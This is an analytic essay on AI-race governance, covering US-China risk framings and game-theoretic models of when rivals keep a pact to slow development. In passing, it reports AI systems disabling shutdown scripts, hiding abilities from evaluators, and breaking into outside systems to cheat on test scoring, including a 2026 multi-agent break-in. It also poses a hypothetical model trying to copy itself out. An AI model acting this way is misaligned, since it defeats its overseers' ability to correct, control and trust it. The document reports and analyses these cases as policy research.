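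Stix and Maas brought the idea to AI policy. They wrote about two groups of researchers, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and the other with more advanced future systems. They recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon and a practical problem is urgent. For instance, both groups might want scientists to take more care in publishing research that others could misuse. The first would be worried about criminals and disinformation, and the second about who might eventually build very powerful systems.

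These researchers risked little by cooperating, because if one group lost interest, the other lost only an ally in a policy debate. A developer that slows down because its rival has promised to do the same could lose its market if the rival changes its mind. The case for such agreements is therefore better at explaining how cooperation begins than how it lasts, and Stix and Maas describe the agreements as a stopgap.

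The main danger is that the agreement breaks down at the first hard case. When the wording of a rule does not settle a question, people turn to its purpose, but here the partners disagree about the purpose. Suppose governments A and B from the table agree to test every model whose training uses more than a fixed amount of computing. A company then builds a model below the limit that can help design a pathogen. B wants to test it, because B joined in order to stop terrorists, but A sees no reason to go beyond the text. Later another company builds a very large model that plans military supplies and cannot help with biology. B wants to exempt it, but A refuses, because A feared powerful systems that act by themselves from the beginning. Each government can now sincerely accuse the other of betraying the agreement.

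Stix and Maas accept that such agreements could be brittle, because the partners have not worked out where their agreement ends. They worry even more about vague agreements. If everybody agrees that developers should act "responsibly", the partners have neither settled their differences nor chosen a policy.

Precise rules, such as speed limits, let partners postpone the hard cases, but progress in AI makes such rules go out of date. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ basic calculations. They note that models trained at this limit will become more capable as algorithms improve. The partners would therefore need to revisit the number, and they can hardly choose a new one without discussing its purpose. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a GCSP opinion article, suggests a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, at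 least a hundred times higher. That threshold is meant to identify the most powerful systems for closer scrutiny, while Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence.

The judges Sunstein describes decide hard cases by comparing them with earlier ones, and the losing party has to accept the result. No court has that power over the United States and China. They could still agree in advance on a procedure for deciding disputed cases, which would partly substitute for a shared purpose if both would accept decisions they disliked.

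The statement "Pacing the Frontier" seems to be ambiguous on purpose. Mowshowitz defends the ambiguity because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, objects to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects that readers will think of recent break-ins by AI agents, while many signers mean the possible end of humanity. If he is right, the statement has made the signers' support for action widely known without making their reasons clear.

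People already disagree about what the statement requires. Schulman wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". In August, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, presented the congressman's support for the statement as part of a call for mandatory rules. The coalition has not had to settle this disagreement because the statement doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. The coalition is therefore good evidence that people can prepare together without agreeing about the danger, but weak evidence that they could keep an agreement that required sacrifices.

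### American and Chinese concerns

The United States and China now share some fears about AI. The GCSP article lists four dangers that recur in official documents around the world: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control, which it calls the most debated. This overlap is stronger evidence that governments describe the risks in similar terms than that they share a willingness to act, because naming a danger does not show how much a government would give up to avoid it.

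The Chinese documents have become quite specific about loss of control. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* in September 2026 under the guidance of the country's cyberspace regulator. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script, models that hid their abilities from evaluators, and models that broke into outside systems to improve their test scores, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. It also warns that AI may come to improve itself at a speed humans can't predict or control. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

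TC260 ranks promoting innovation as its first priority, and CNA reports that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable. China and the United States disagree about the value of being first. Amodei's September proposal combined pacing AI development with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. TC260 lists export controls among the risks of AI because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. The state newspaper China Daily called the American appeals for a slower pace a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

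The rules differ as well. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Framework 3.0 is only guidance, and that China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public.

| Stage | American laws and proposals | Chinese rules and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Amodei proposes outside evaluators with the access of an employee, which no law yet requires | Guidance asks developers to check safety, and regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public services |
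| Before release | A June 2026 executive order tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days' access | Some public services need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator |
| After an accident | State laws in California and New York require developers to report serious incidents | Frameworks call for rapid reporting |

The United States and China could both support testing AI systems before release without agreeing on why the tests matter. China has already accepted some delay for its own reasons. According to CNA, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the regulator finished its rules. Warnings about accidents require even less agreement. The incident channel that the United States proposed to China in September 2026 could be useful to both governments, whether each mainly fears rogue AI or a misunderstanding with its rival.

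A rule about tests before release would have to settle whether publishing a model's weights counts as release. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Many Chinese developers publish theirs so that anyone can download and change them, while the leading American companies keep theirs private. Zhao notes that publishing weights may not clearly count as offering a service to the public under Chinese rules. American negotiators would probably insist that publication counts as release, since a developer cannot recall the copies, and that reading would mostly burden Chinese companies.

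An associate professor at Tsinghua University argued in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025) that states now compete over the definition of AI risk, and that a unified framework is neither achievable nor necessary. That seems right for accident warnings and probably for many tests, but it is harder to accept for an agreement on pacing. If the agreement left American chip controls in place, China would have to accept one danger that it has itself identified to reduce another, while lifting the controls would endanger the lead that Amodei considers important for American security. The two sides disagree about what the rule should be, and they cannot resolve that by leaving their reasons unstated.

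## How much perceived danger it takes to sustain restraint

The more a partner could gain by racing, the more danger it must see before it accepts restraint. Several recent models quantify this trade-off. Their numbers are illustrations, not estimates of the real danger, but they show which beliefs matter most and how far two partners' beliefs can differ before one of them stops cooperating.

### Breaking an agreement to win a race

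The simplest of these models is in an appendix to Aarne and Petrie's study of chips that can prove how their owners use them. Two powers have an agreement on AI. Each can keep it or cheat in secret, and once one side catches the other cheating, the agreement ends and both race. The agreement is worth 1 to each side, and winning the race is worth U. Losing the race or suffering a disaster is worth 0. Let p be the chance that the race ends in disaster, and q the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no disaster.

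A cheat collects U only if the race avoids disaster and it then wins, so cheating is worth U(1 − p)q on average. Both sides prefer to keep the agreement if

U(1 − p)q < 1.

With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, which Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable, the agreement holds as long as q stays below 0.74. A side would therefore need odds of about three to one in its favour before cheating made sense. They think chips of this kind could expose cheating early enough to make such odds very unlikely.

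The value of U is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity would put U between 2 and 10, while a state content with its present position would put it close to 1. Setting U to 2 lowers the limit on q from 0.74 to 0.56.

For p, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure because the survey answers include futures in which states cooperate, and probably leave out wars that an AI race might cause. They also argue that nobody would seek an agreement if the danger looked very low. That is a good reason to expect a high p when the partners sign, but p could still fall afterwards.

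If the danger is great enough, even certain victory does not justify cheating. Setting q to 1 in the condition gives U(1 − p) < 1, which holds whenever p is above 1 − 1/U. At U = 1.5, that threshold is one third. The paper prints the threshold as 1/U, which does not follow from its own condition and is presumably a slip. The printed threshold is correct only at U = 2, and is too high for smaller prizes and too low for larger ones. At U = 4, it is 0.25 when it should be 0.75. An agreement at p = 0.3 would therefore count as safe, although a cheat with an 80% chance of winning would expect 2.24, more than twice the value of the agreement.

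Aarne and Petrie doubt that any level of danger would make cheating pointless for a side that was sure to win. A side with a long lead could give up part of it to make its systems safer, which would lower p. The threshold is therefore more useful as a warning that large prizes encourage cheating than as a guarantee of restraint.

### Two partners with different fears

Both sides have the same p in the model, but each applies the condition to its own choice, so their beliefs could differ. The table shows the value of cheating when U = 1.5. The last two columns change one assumption, explained below.

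| Believed chance of disaster | q = 0.8, losing worth 0 | q = 0.6, losing worth 0 | q = 0.8, losing worth 0.5 | q = 0.6, losing worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 16.7% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| 0% | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.10 |

Suppose the first to cheat has an 80% chance of winning, and staying in the agreement is worth 1. A partner that puts the danger at 30% expects 0.84 from cheating and stays, while one that puts it at 10% expects 1.08 and leaves. The two options are worth the same to a partner that puts the danger at about 16.7%. If both partners started at 30%, the agreement would survive if one of them lowered its estimate to 20%, but not if it went down to 15%.

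The doubter's change of mind also affects the partner that still believes in the danger. If the doubter cheats first, the cautious partner has only a 20% chance of winning a race that it considers 30% likely to end in disaster. Its expected payoff is then 0.21, compared with 0.84 if it cheats first. It would much rather have the agreement, but once it expects the doubter to cheat, it does better by cheating first. A false rumour that the other side had stopped worrying could have the same effect.

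The doubter gains only 0.08 by leaving, so the other partner could keep it in the agreement by making staying worth slightly more than 1.08. Aarne and Petrie suggest concessions of this kind to bring in a leading state that would probably win without an agreement.

When q falls to 0.6, both partners stay. Even a partner that saw no danger would stay, because leaving would mean exchanging a certain 1 for a 60% chance of 1.5 and a 40% chance of nothing, which is worth 0.9. If this were true in general, an agreement with quick enough detection would last whatever its partners believed about disaster, because their fear of losing the race would be enough to sustain it.

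The result depends on treating defeat as no better than disaster. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat is instead worth 0.5, cheating is worth (1 − p)(1.5q + 0.5(1 − q)), which is 1.1 when q is 0.6 and p is 0. The partner that sees no danger now leaves, and a partner stays only if it puts the danger above about 9%. When q is 0.8, the break-even belief rises from 17% to 23%.

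In this model, the less a state fears defeat, the more it must fear disaster before it will keep the agreement. The opposite holds in the RAND study, where restraint slows the race without ending it.

A promise to share the winnings can also lower the level of perceived danger needed to sustain restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes windfall clauses, under which the winner of a race gives part of its gains to the loser. If such a clause cuts the value of winning from 1.5 to 1.2 and raises the value of losing from 0.5 to 0.8, the break-even belief at q = 0.8 falls from 23% to about 11%. The clause helps only if the partners expect the winner to honour it, which is doubtful if winning makes a state too powerful to punish.

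### How bad a disaster would be

The forum essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* allows disaster to be far worse than defeat. It takes a world in which nobody builds superintelligence as its zero point and assumes that a side that builds alone is certain to get there first. Building alone then stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds

gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from disaster).

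If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the perceived chance of disaster must exceed 50% to sustain restraint. The threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. This rule generalizes 1 − 1/U. In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning brings a gain of 0.5 over the agreement and disaster brings a loss of 1, so the threshold is again one third.

The essay calls nine to one a conservative ratio, since disaster would mean a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. One reader replied that a decision-maker who expects AI to save them from ageing and death might value building it quickly very highly. That decision-maker's ratio would be lower, so they would tolerate more danger.

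By the same rule, someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% and uses a ratio of 99 to 1 should want restraint. Someone who puts it at 30% and uses a ratio of 1 to 1 should want to build, and should still want to build if persuaded that the chance is 40%.

The essay also makes the temptation as large as possible, because building alone raises the chance of winning the prize from zero to near certainty. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, a country that accelerates alone starts from an even chance. If accelerating raises that chance from 50% to 70%, the expected loss from disaster has to outweigh only a fifth of the difference in value between first and second place. So much less perceived danger is enough to restrain a country that doubts it can pull far ahead by cutting corners.

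### When firms can react to each other

In the models so far, a partner makes a single choice. Real developers adjust their speed continually and watch what their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh study this situation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each of their two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready to handle, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1.

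Once the leader is above the threshold, the hazard rate measures how likely disaster is in the next moment if it has not happened yet. The rate can rise as the leader moves further above the threshold, but it does not depend on the follower's capability. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability increases.

The main theorem concerns two simple patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level at the threshold advance along with it, and if one gets ahead, the other races to catch up. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on how the hazard rate compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. (The paper uses an "effective" hazard that condenses a rising rate into one number. If the rate is the same everywhere above the threshold, the effective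 hazard is simply that rate.)

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so that safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, permanent racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. From 0.5 to 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, permanent pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing is not.

The lower cutoff is a hazard rate of 0.5. Below it, the firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so they have nothing to gain from an agreement. When both race, each firm's profit grows at a rate of 1, because its own progress adds 2 and its rival's subtracts 1. When both pace, progress happens at half speed and profit grows at 0.5. Racing therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate, which a hazard rate of 0.5 exactly cancels.

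The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, it gives up half of the growth that comes from its own capability, which is a loss of 1, but it avoids the hazard while it stays ahead. Slowing down unilaterally is therefore worth it only if the hazard rate is above 1.

These are high levels of danger. The model's unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to raise its capability by 1, a gain that multiplies its profit about sevenfold if its rival stands still. Over that period, a hazard rate of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster, and a rate of 1 means 63%. The cutoffs are so high partly because the firms lose only their future profit in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms cared about the harm to everyone else.

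### Why expectations decide the middle region

The table applies the model's formulas to two firms that both start at the safety threshold. It shows one firm's discounted profit at a discount rate of 3, the rate used in the paper's illustrations.

| Hazard rate | Both pace | Both race | Races while the rival keeps pacing | Paces while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
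| 0.75 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.267 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.75, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but each would do better still by racing while its rival kept pacing. If neither could respond to the other, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing lasts because the rival does respond, so a firm that speeds up soon faces a racing rival and ends up with a profit of about 0.364 instead of 0.444. If the rival takes a long time to notice, the profit from speeding up rises back towards 0.444, and restraint needs a higher hazard. At 1.2, restraint doesn't depend on the threat of a response, because a firm would lose by racing even if its rival never reacted.

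The threat works only if each firm expects the other to pace as long as it does so itself. A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens gets 0.364 by racing and 0.267 by pacing. Pacing would not make it safer, because the rival would take the lead and create the same danger. So even if two pairs of firms all agreed that the hazard rate was 0.75, one pair could pace forever while the other raced until disaster.

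A small difference in profit can be enough to make a firm race. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a slight lead can either race from the start or slow down until its rival draws level and then resume racing. Against a rival that races throughout, the leader earns a profit of 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. It therefore races for 1.5% more profit, although both firms would prefer to hold back if each could count on the other to do the same.

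At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Hassabis said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant what they said, they already see enough danger to pause if their competitors do, though not enough to pause alone.

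*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a smaller AI disaster would not slow a race already under way, because the prize for winning would be unchanged. This is right in the middle region, where an accident that raised both firms' estimates from 0.6 to 0.9 would not stop them if each still expected the other to race. But an accident that raised their estimates from 0.9 to 1.2 would give whichever firm was ahead a reason to slow down unilaterally. The effect of a warning therefore depends on what the partners believed before it.

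### Faster safety research and a late start

If safety research advances at 0.9 of racing speed instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, which correspond to chances of disaster of about 10% and 18% over one unit of time. Restraint takes less perceived danger because a firm that paces can now move almost as fast as one that races. A firm that believes the hazard rate is 0.3 would race at the slower research speed but could pace at the faster one, without changing its view of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that pacing is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster, when the hazard is higher and, if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, when firms are more patient.

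This result assumes that faster safety research does not change the hazard at a given distance above the threshold. A real developer might take rapid progress in safety as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. If its estimate of the danger fell from 0.3 to 0.05, it would race even with the faster safety research. Whether progress in safety helps an arrangement last may therefore depend on how the partners interpret it.

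Restraint also depends on how far models are above the safety threshold when a pause begins. Models above the threshold remain dangerous during the pause, and the further above it they are, the longer firms must wait for safety to catch up. Beyond a certain distance, even two equally advanced firms that are otherwise willing to pace would rather keep racing, because they would give up too much growth by waiting while remaining exposed to disaster. An agreement that both would have kept a year earlier may no longer be worth keeping, even though the danger has grown.

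### One doubter is enough

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms believe in the same hazard. Letting them disagree extends the paper, but the argument for the lower cutoff still holds because it concerns one firm at a time. A firm that starts level with its rival at the threshold and races forever will always be at the front. Whatever its rival does, the firm therefore faces, by its own estimate, the same risk as in a mutual race and earns at least as much. If it thinks a mutual race is better than mutual pacing, no response by the rival can persuade it to pace.

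Suppose that g is 0.5, and that firm A puts the hazard rate at 0.3 while firm B puts it at 0.75. Each knows the other's estimate but can't change it. A expects at least 0.435 from racing and 0.400 from pacing together with B, so it races. Knowing that A will race, B expects 0.364 from racing and 0.267 from pacing, so it races too, even though it considers the danger much greater than A does.

More fear on B's side would not solve the problem, because pacing requires the less worried firm to believe in a rate of at least 0.5. If B believed in a rate of 1.2, it would slow down while it was ahead, but A would catch up and overtake it. From then on B's restraint would protect nobody, and B would do better by racing (0.313) than by pacing (0.238). Pacing would be possible if both firms believed in the average of their two rates, 0.75, but not while A believes in 0.3.

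The two firms need not agree on anything beyond that. They could still pace together if one believed the rate was 0.6 and the other 1.2. If safety research sped up to 0.9, even the original pair could pace, because A's estimate of 0.3 would be above both cutoffs. Partners who cannot agree about the danger may do better to make restraint less burdensome than to keep arguing.

### Leaders and laggards

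When one partner is ahead, the two can need different levels of fear to hold back, even if they agree about everything else. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. A state that pauses puts safety first and can still win. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

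A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. The main variable is C, which is how bad it would be to lose control, relative to the value of a safe victory. The other two variables are the size of the leader's advantage and how uncertain the outcome of the race is. Depending on these three variables, the states face one of four situations, which the paper calls worlds. In "Preemption", both states race. In "Trust", both could pause or both could race, as in a stag hunt. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause.

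The table uses the paper's formulas for a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. In the right-hand column, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Cost of losing control (C) | The states are level | One state is well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

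Evenly matched states can pause together once C is above about 1.6 if they trust each other, and once it is above about 8.9 even if they don't. When one state is well ahead, it pauses regardless of what the laggard does once C is above about 1.35, since it will probably win anyway and has little reason to take the risk. The laggard pauses too only if C is above about 3.6, because racing while the leader pauses can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and it must strongly fear disaster to give that up.

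The paper assumes that both states share the same estimate of C, the cost of losing control. If their estimates can differ, the laggard's must be more than two and a half times the level at which the leader would pause. Agreement about the danger is therefore not enough, because the laggard may have to fear it more than the leader does. Chinese officials generally regard AI as governable, so they may not fear it more than American officials do.

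A smaller prize for winning also helps. If the loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets, the severity of disaster needed for evenly matched states to trust each other to pause falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. Convincing two rivals that the loser would keep this much would help a pause about as much as convincing them that a disaster would be twice as bad as they thought.

Roussel and colleagues differ from Fudenberg and Koh on what a state or firm can achieve alone. In the four-worlds model, only the winner's caution matters. A state that pauses might still win and make the outcome safe, so enough fear can lead it to pause even when its rival races. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger at every moment comes from the most advanced system, so a firm that falls behind a racing rival makes nobody safer. Their assumption seems closer to the truth if AI systems can escape control during development,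 well before anybody has won, as the break-ins of 2026 suggest.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Among other evidence, they cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Such polls don't measure how much a government would sacrifice to avoid the danger, so we can't use them to tell whether a government's C is 1 or 5. In the model, that difference determines whether the government races.

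### When a race looks too dangerous to resume

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds that greater fear can sometimes weaken an agreement between two countries to pause development. If one secretly resumes, the other can restart its own programme or go on waiting. The prospect of a restart deters cheating. But restarting turns a one-sided breach into a two-sided race, and a country that considers such a race nearly suicidal may prefer to let the cheating country win.

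In Gan's main example, the chance of disaster is 20% if one country develops AI and 40% if both do. If one country cheats on an agreement to stop, the victim can restart its own development and recover half of the control over the future that it would otherwise lose. After allowing for the 40% risk, this is a gain of 1.2, against a loss of 0.8 from the extra development and danger. The victim therefore restarts, and the cheat should expect it to. If the other numbers stay the same, restarting stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster with both countries developing AI exceeds about 53%. The cheat can then ignore the threat of a restart, and no amount of monitoring will deter it.

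Gan also tries the risks from a published scenario, in which a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in disaster. At first the leading country would not restart the race. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after about six months the threat to restart becomes believable. Cooperation then works until shortly after the tenth month, when the monitoring it requires becomes too expensive. In a milder version, where a race has a 28% chance of ending in disaster, the threat is believable from the first day, but cooperation is worth so much less that the countries would pay for enough monitoring only for the first few days.

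The dates depend on values Gan chose for illustration, but the problem is familiar from nuclear deterrence, where a threat to retaliate is hard to believe if carrying it out would destroy the country that made it. The problem is still distant for AI, since few governments act as if a race is more likely than not to end in disaster.

### What the models leave out

In the models of Aarne and Petrie, Fudenberg and Koh, and Roussel and colleagues, the two players hold the same view of the danger. Roussel and colleagues would like to see extensions that cover differing beliefs, which they expect to affect whether a pause is rational. The examples above, in which partners disagree, apply the models' conditions to each side separately and assume that each side knows what the other believes.

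More players would probably make restraint harder. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms can expect to profit from reaching AGI when there are few of them, but that above a critical number they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Two-player models omit this effect, so they may understate the danger needed for restraint in an industry with half a dozen serious competitors.

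All three models also assume that the other side is rational. *Racing to Ruin* drops this assumption and lets each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. In this part of the paper, each firm would stop at once if it were sure the other would too. But when each has little confidence in the other's rationality, every equilibrium still ends in disaster. With moderate confidence, the firms may stop immediately or race to the end. With high confidence, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. So even when a race looks very dangerous, each side also needs some confidence that the other can stop.

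Domestic politics is missing as well. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American government facing an election every four years may make choices that harm the country in the long run. A president who put the danger at 30% could still leave an agreement if voters, donors or the armed forces saw only the drawbacks of staying in it.

Finally, the players in these models know from the start how dangerous a race would be and learn nothing more about it. The models can therefore identify how low a partner's estimate of the danger must fall before it leaves an arrangement, but not how likely that fall is or whether other partners' estimates would fall at the same time.

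## How partners' views of the risk come apart

Two developers that agree on the level of danger when they sign a pact can disagree widely a year later, even if both are careful and honest. One may learn something it cannot share, or they may interpret the same event differently. Their views can also diverge when one pulls ahead of the other or changes its leaders.

### Hidden models

A developer studies its new models before anyone outside the company can use them, so it learns about their dangers first. Suppose an unreleased model at company A tries to copy itself to an outside server, and A raises its estimate of the danger from 10% to 20%. Company B knows only A's public models, which are weaker and better behaved, so it stays at 10%. When A proposes tighter limits, B cannot tell whether A has found something alarming or wants to slow a competitor. A could show B the model, but B would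 then learn how advanced A is. If A's new model instead does unusually well in safety tests, A may ask for looser limits, and B will think the request reckless.

Secrecy also makes cheating more profitable. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model by assuming that rivals cannot see a firm's new capabilities until the firm deploys them, after a fixed lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival reacts and makes pacing harder to sustain. The firms in this extension still agree about the hazard, but real partners would have to guess both what a rival has built and what the rival has learned from building it.

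### One incident, two readings

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and then cheat on it. One partner might conclude that large groups of AI systems will work together to escape human control, while another might see only a badly sealed test environment at OpenAI, which engineers can fix.

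Both readings can be rational. Suppose two companies start with a 10% probability that AI is hard to control, and company A thinks such a break-in is three times as likely if AI is hard to control as if it is easy to control. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, A's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. Company B blames the test environment, thinks the break-in was equally likely either way, and stays at 10%. If B also thinks a quick repair is half as likely if AI is hard to control, seeing one lowers its estimate to about 5%. A's estimate is then about five times B's, although both companies started at 10% and know the same facts.

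People also interpret restraint differently. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first block the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Those who expected a block soon saw Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who predicted a later date argued that governments have less need to act when companies restrain themselves.

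People who are alarmed by the same events can disagree about the remedy. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both supported a slower pace in September. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was not enough. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and said that companies exaggerate how hard it is to coordinate and could stop on their own.

### Quiet years

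If an arrangement works, its members see fewer accidents, and they may conclude that they never needed it. Suppose two partners think it equally likely that unrestrained development would cause a serious accident in 30% of years or in 5%. They agree to pace development, which reduces the rate to 2% in either case, and three years pass without an accident.

The three quiet years give the partners no information about which rate is right, because they were equally likely under both. A partner that understands this still gives each rate a 50% chance. If the other partner reasons as if development had been unrestrained, it calculates that three quiet years had a 34% chance at the higher rate and an 86% chance at the lower one, so its belief in the higher rate falls from 50% to 29%.

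The second partner may have sincere and reasonable doubts that the pact had much effect, in which case the two disagree about what prevents harm. They could test this by loosening the limits, but that would expose them to the danger they disagree about.

### A new leader in the race, or in the company

A partner can decide to leave without changing its estimate of the danger. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, a partner that puts the danger at 10% stays with a 60% chance of winning but leaves with an 80% chance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects states' incentives to be sensitive to the gap between the leader and its closest rival. He estimates the American lead over China at about seven months.

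When a company has more to gain from racing, its managers may also be more easily persuaded that racing is safe. But a lead over rivals can make restraint easier, as it does in the four-worlds model of Roussel and colleagues. A lead probably threatens cooperation most when it is long enough to make victory likely but too short to leave time for safety work.

Finke also thinks a state's view of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than its views in other areas of policy. Elections can speed this up, since a new government takes over an existing agreement but may not share the beliefs that led its predecessor to sign it.

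A company's view of the risk can change even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose five of a company's ten managers put the risk at 20% and the other five put it at 2%, for an average of 11%. If three of the worried managers resign, the average falls to about 7%. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. A resignation like this removes a worried person from the company but can make the worry more public. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the head of one of Anthropic's safety teams responded by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

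### The Saviour's Trap

Partners can agree about the danger of AI in general and still disagree about whose AI is dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "Saviour's Trap", in which an actor races because it believes that its own safety work is better than its rival's. If the winner takes everything, the advantage of deploying first over letting the rival do so is

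sV − I + D(s − r).

V is the value of the prize, I the cost of the investment and D the loss from a disaster. The actor believes that its own AI would be safe with probability s and its rival's with probability r. The last term, D(s − r), is the "saviour premium", the harm the actor expects to prevent by developing AI before a less careful rival does.

Suppose V is 100, I is 120, s is 0.8 and r is 0.7. If the loss from a disaster would be 200, going first is worth 80 − 120 + 20, or −20, and the actor lets its rival go ahead. If the loss would be 1,000, the premium rises from 20 to 100 and going first is worth 60, so greater fear of disaster leads the actor to race. Both rivals can reason this way at once if each puts its own chance of success at 80% and the other's at 70%, although at least one must be wrong.

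However, the formula compares deploying first only with letting the rival deploy. When a disaster has a payoff of −1,000, the actor expects −240 if it deploys and −300 if its rival does, but both would get 0 if neither deployed. If the actor trusted its rival to wait, it would be much better off waiting too. The paper leaves out this option because it assumes that the race is already under way. The trap therefore gives partners a strong reason to verify each other's restraint, but it doesn't prove that frightened actors will always race.

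The paper finds the same reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. These statements are weak evidence of their motives, since "we are the safer ones" is also a convenient justification for a profitable decision. Amodei has since called for pacing AI development, so someone can evidently be confident in their own safety work and still support joint restraint.

The paper links the trap to the "unilateralist's curse". If several developers can each release a dangerous technology, and each estimates its safety honestly but imperfectly, the most optimistic one will release it. The technology is therefore released more often than the average estimate would justify. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that sufficiently rational actors can correct for this even without talking to each other, just as careful bidders at an auction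 bid less because the winner has often overestimated the item's value. A developer that finds it is the only one to think a release is safe should suspect it has made a mistake.

### Shifts that partners share and shifts that divide them

Suppose two developers, A and B, will each keep a pact as long as they put the risk at 10% or more, and both start at 15%. If both estimates fall to 8%, they can end the pact by agreement and neither will feel cheated. If A's estimate instead rises to 30% while B's falls to 8%, B leaves and A considers B reckless, even though the average estimate has gone up. A change that divides partners harms their relations more than one they share. But a mistaken fall in the estimates may be more dangerous when the partners share it, because none of them will object to ending the pact.

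Many people in the AI industry have changed their minds at the same time about when AGI will arrive. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expectations of early AGI rose and then fell during 2025. People had hoped that training models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also improve them at messier tasks, but became less hopeful as the year went on.

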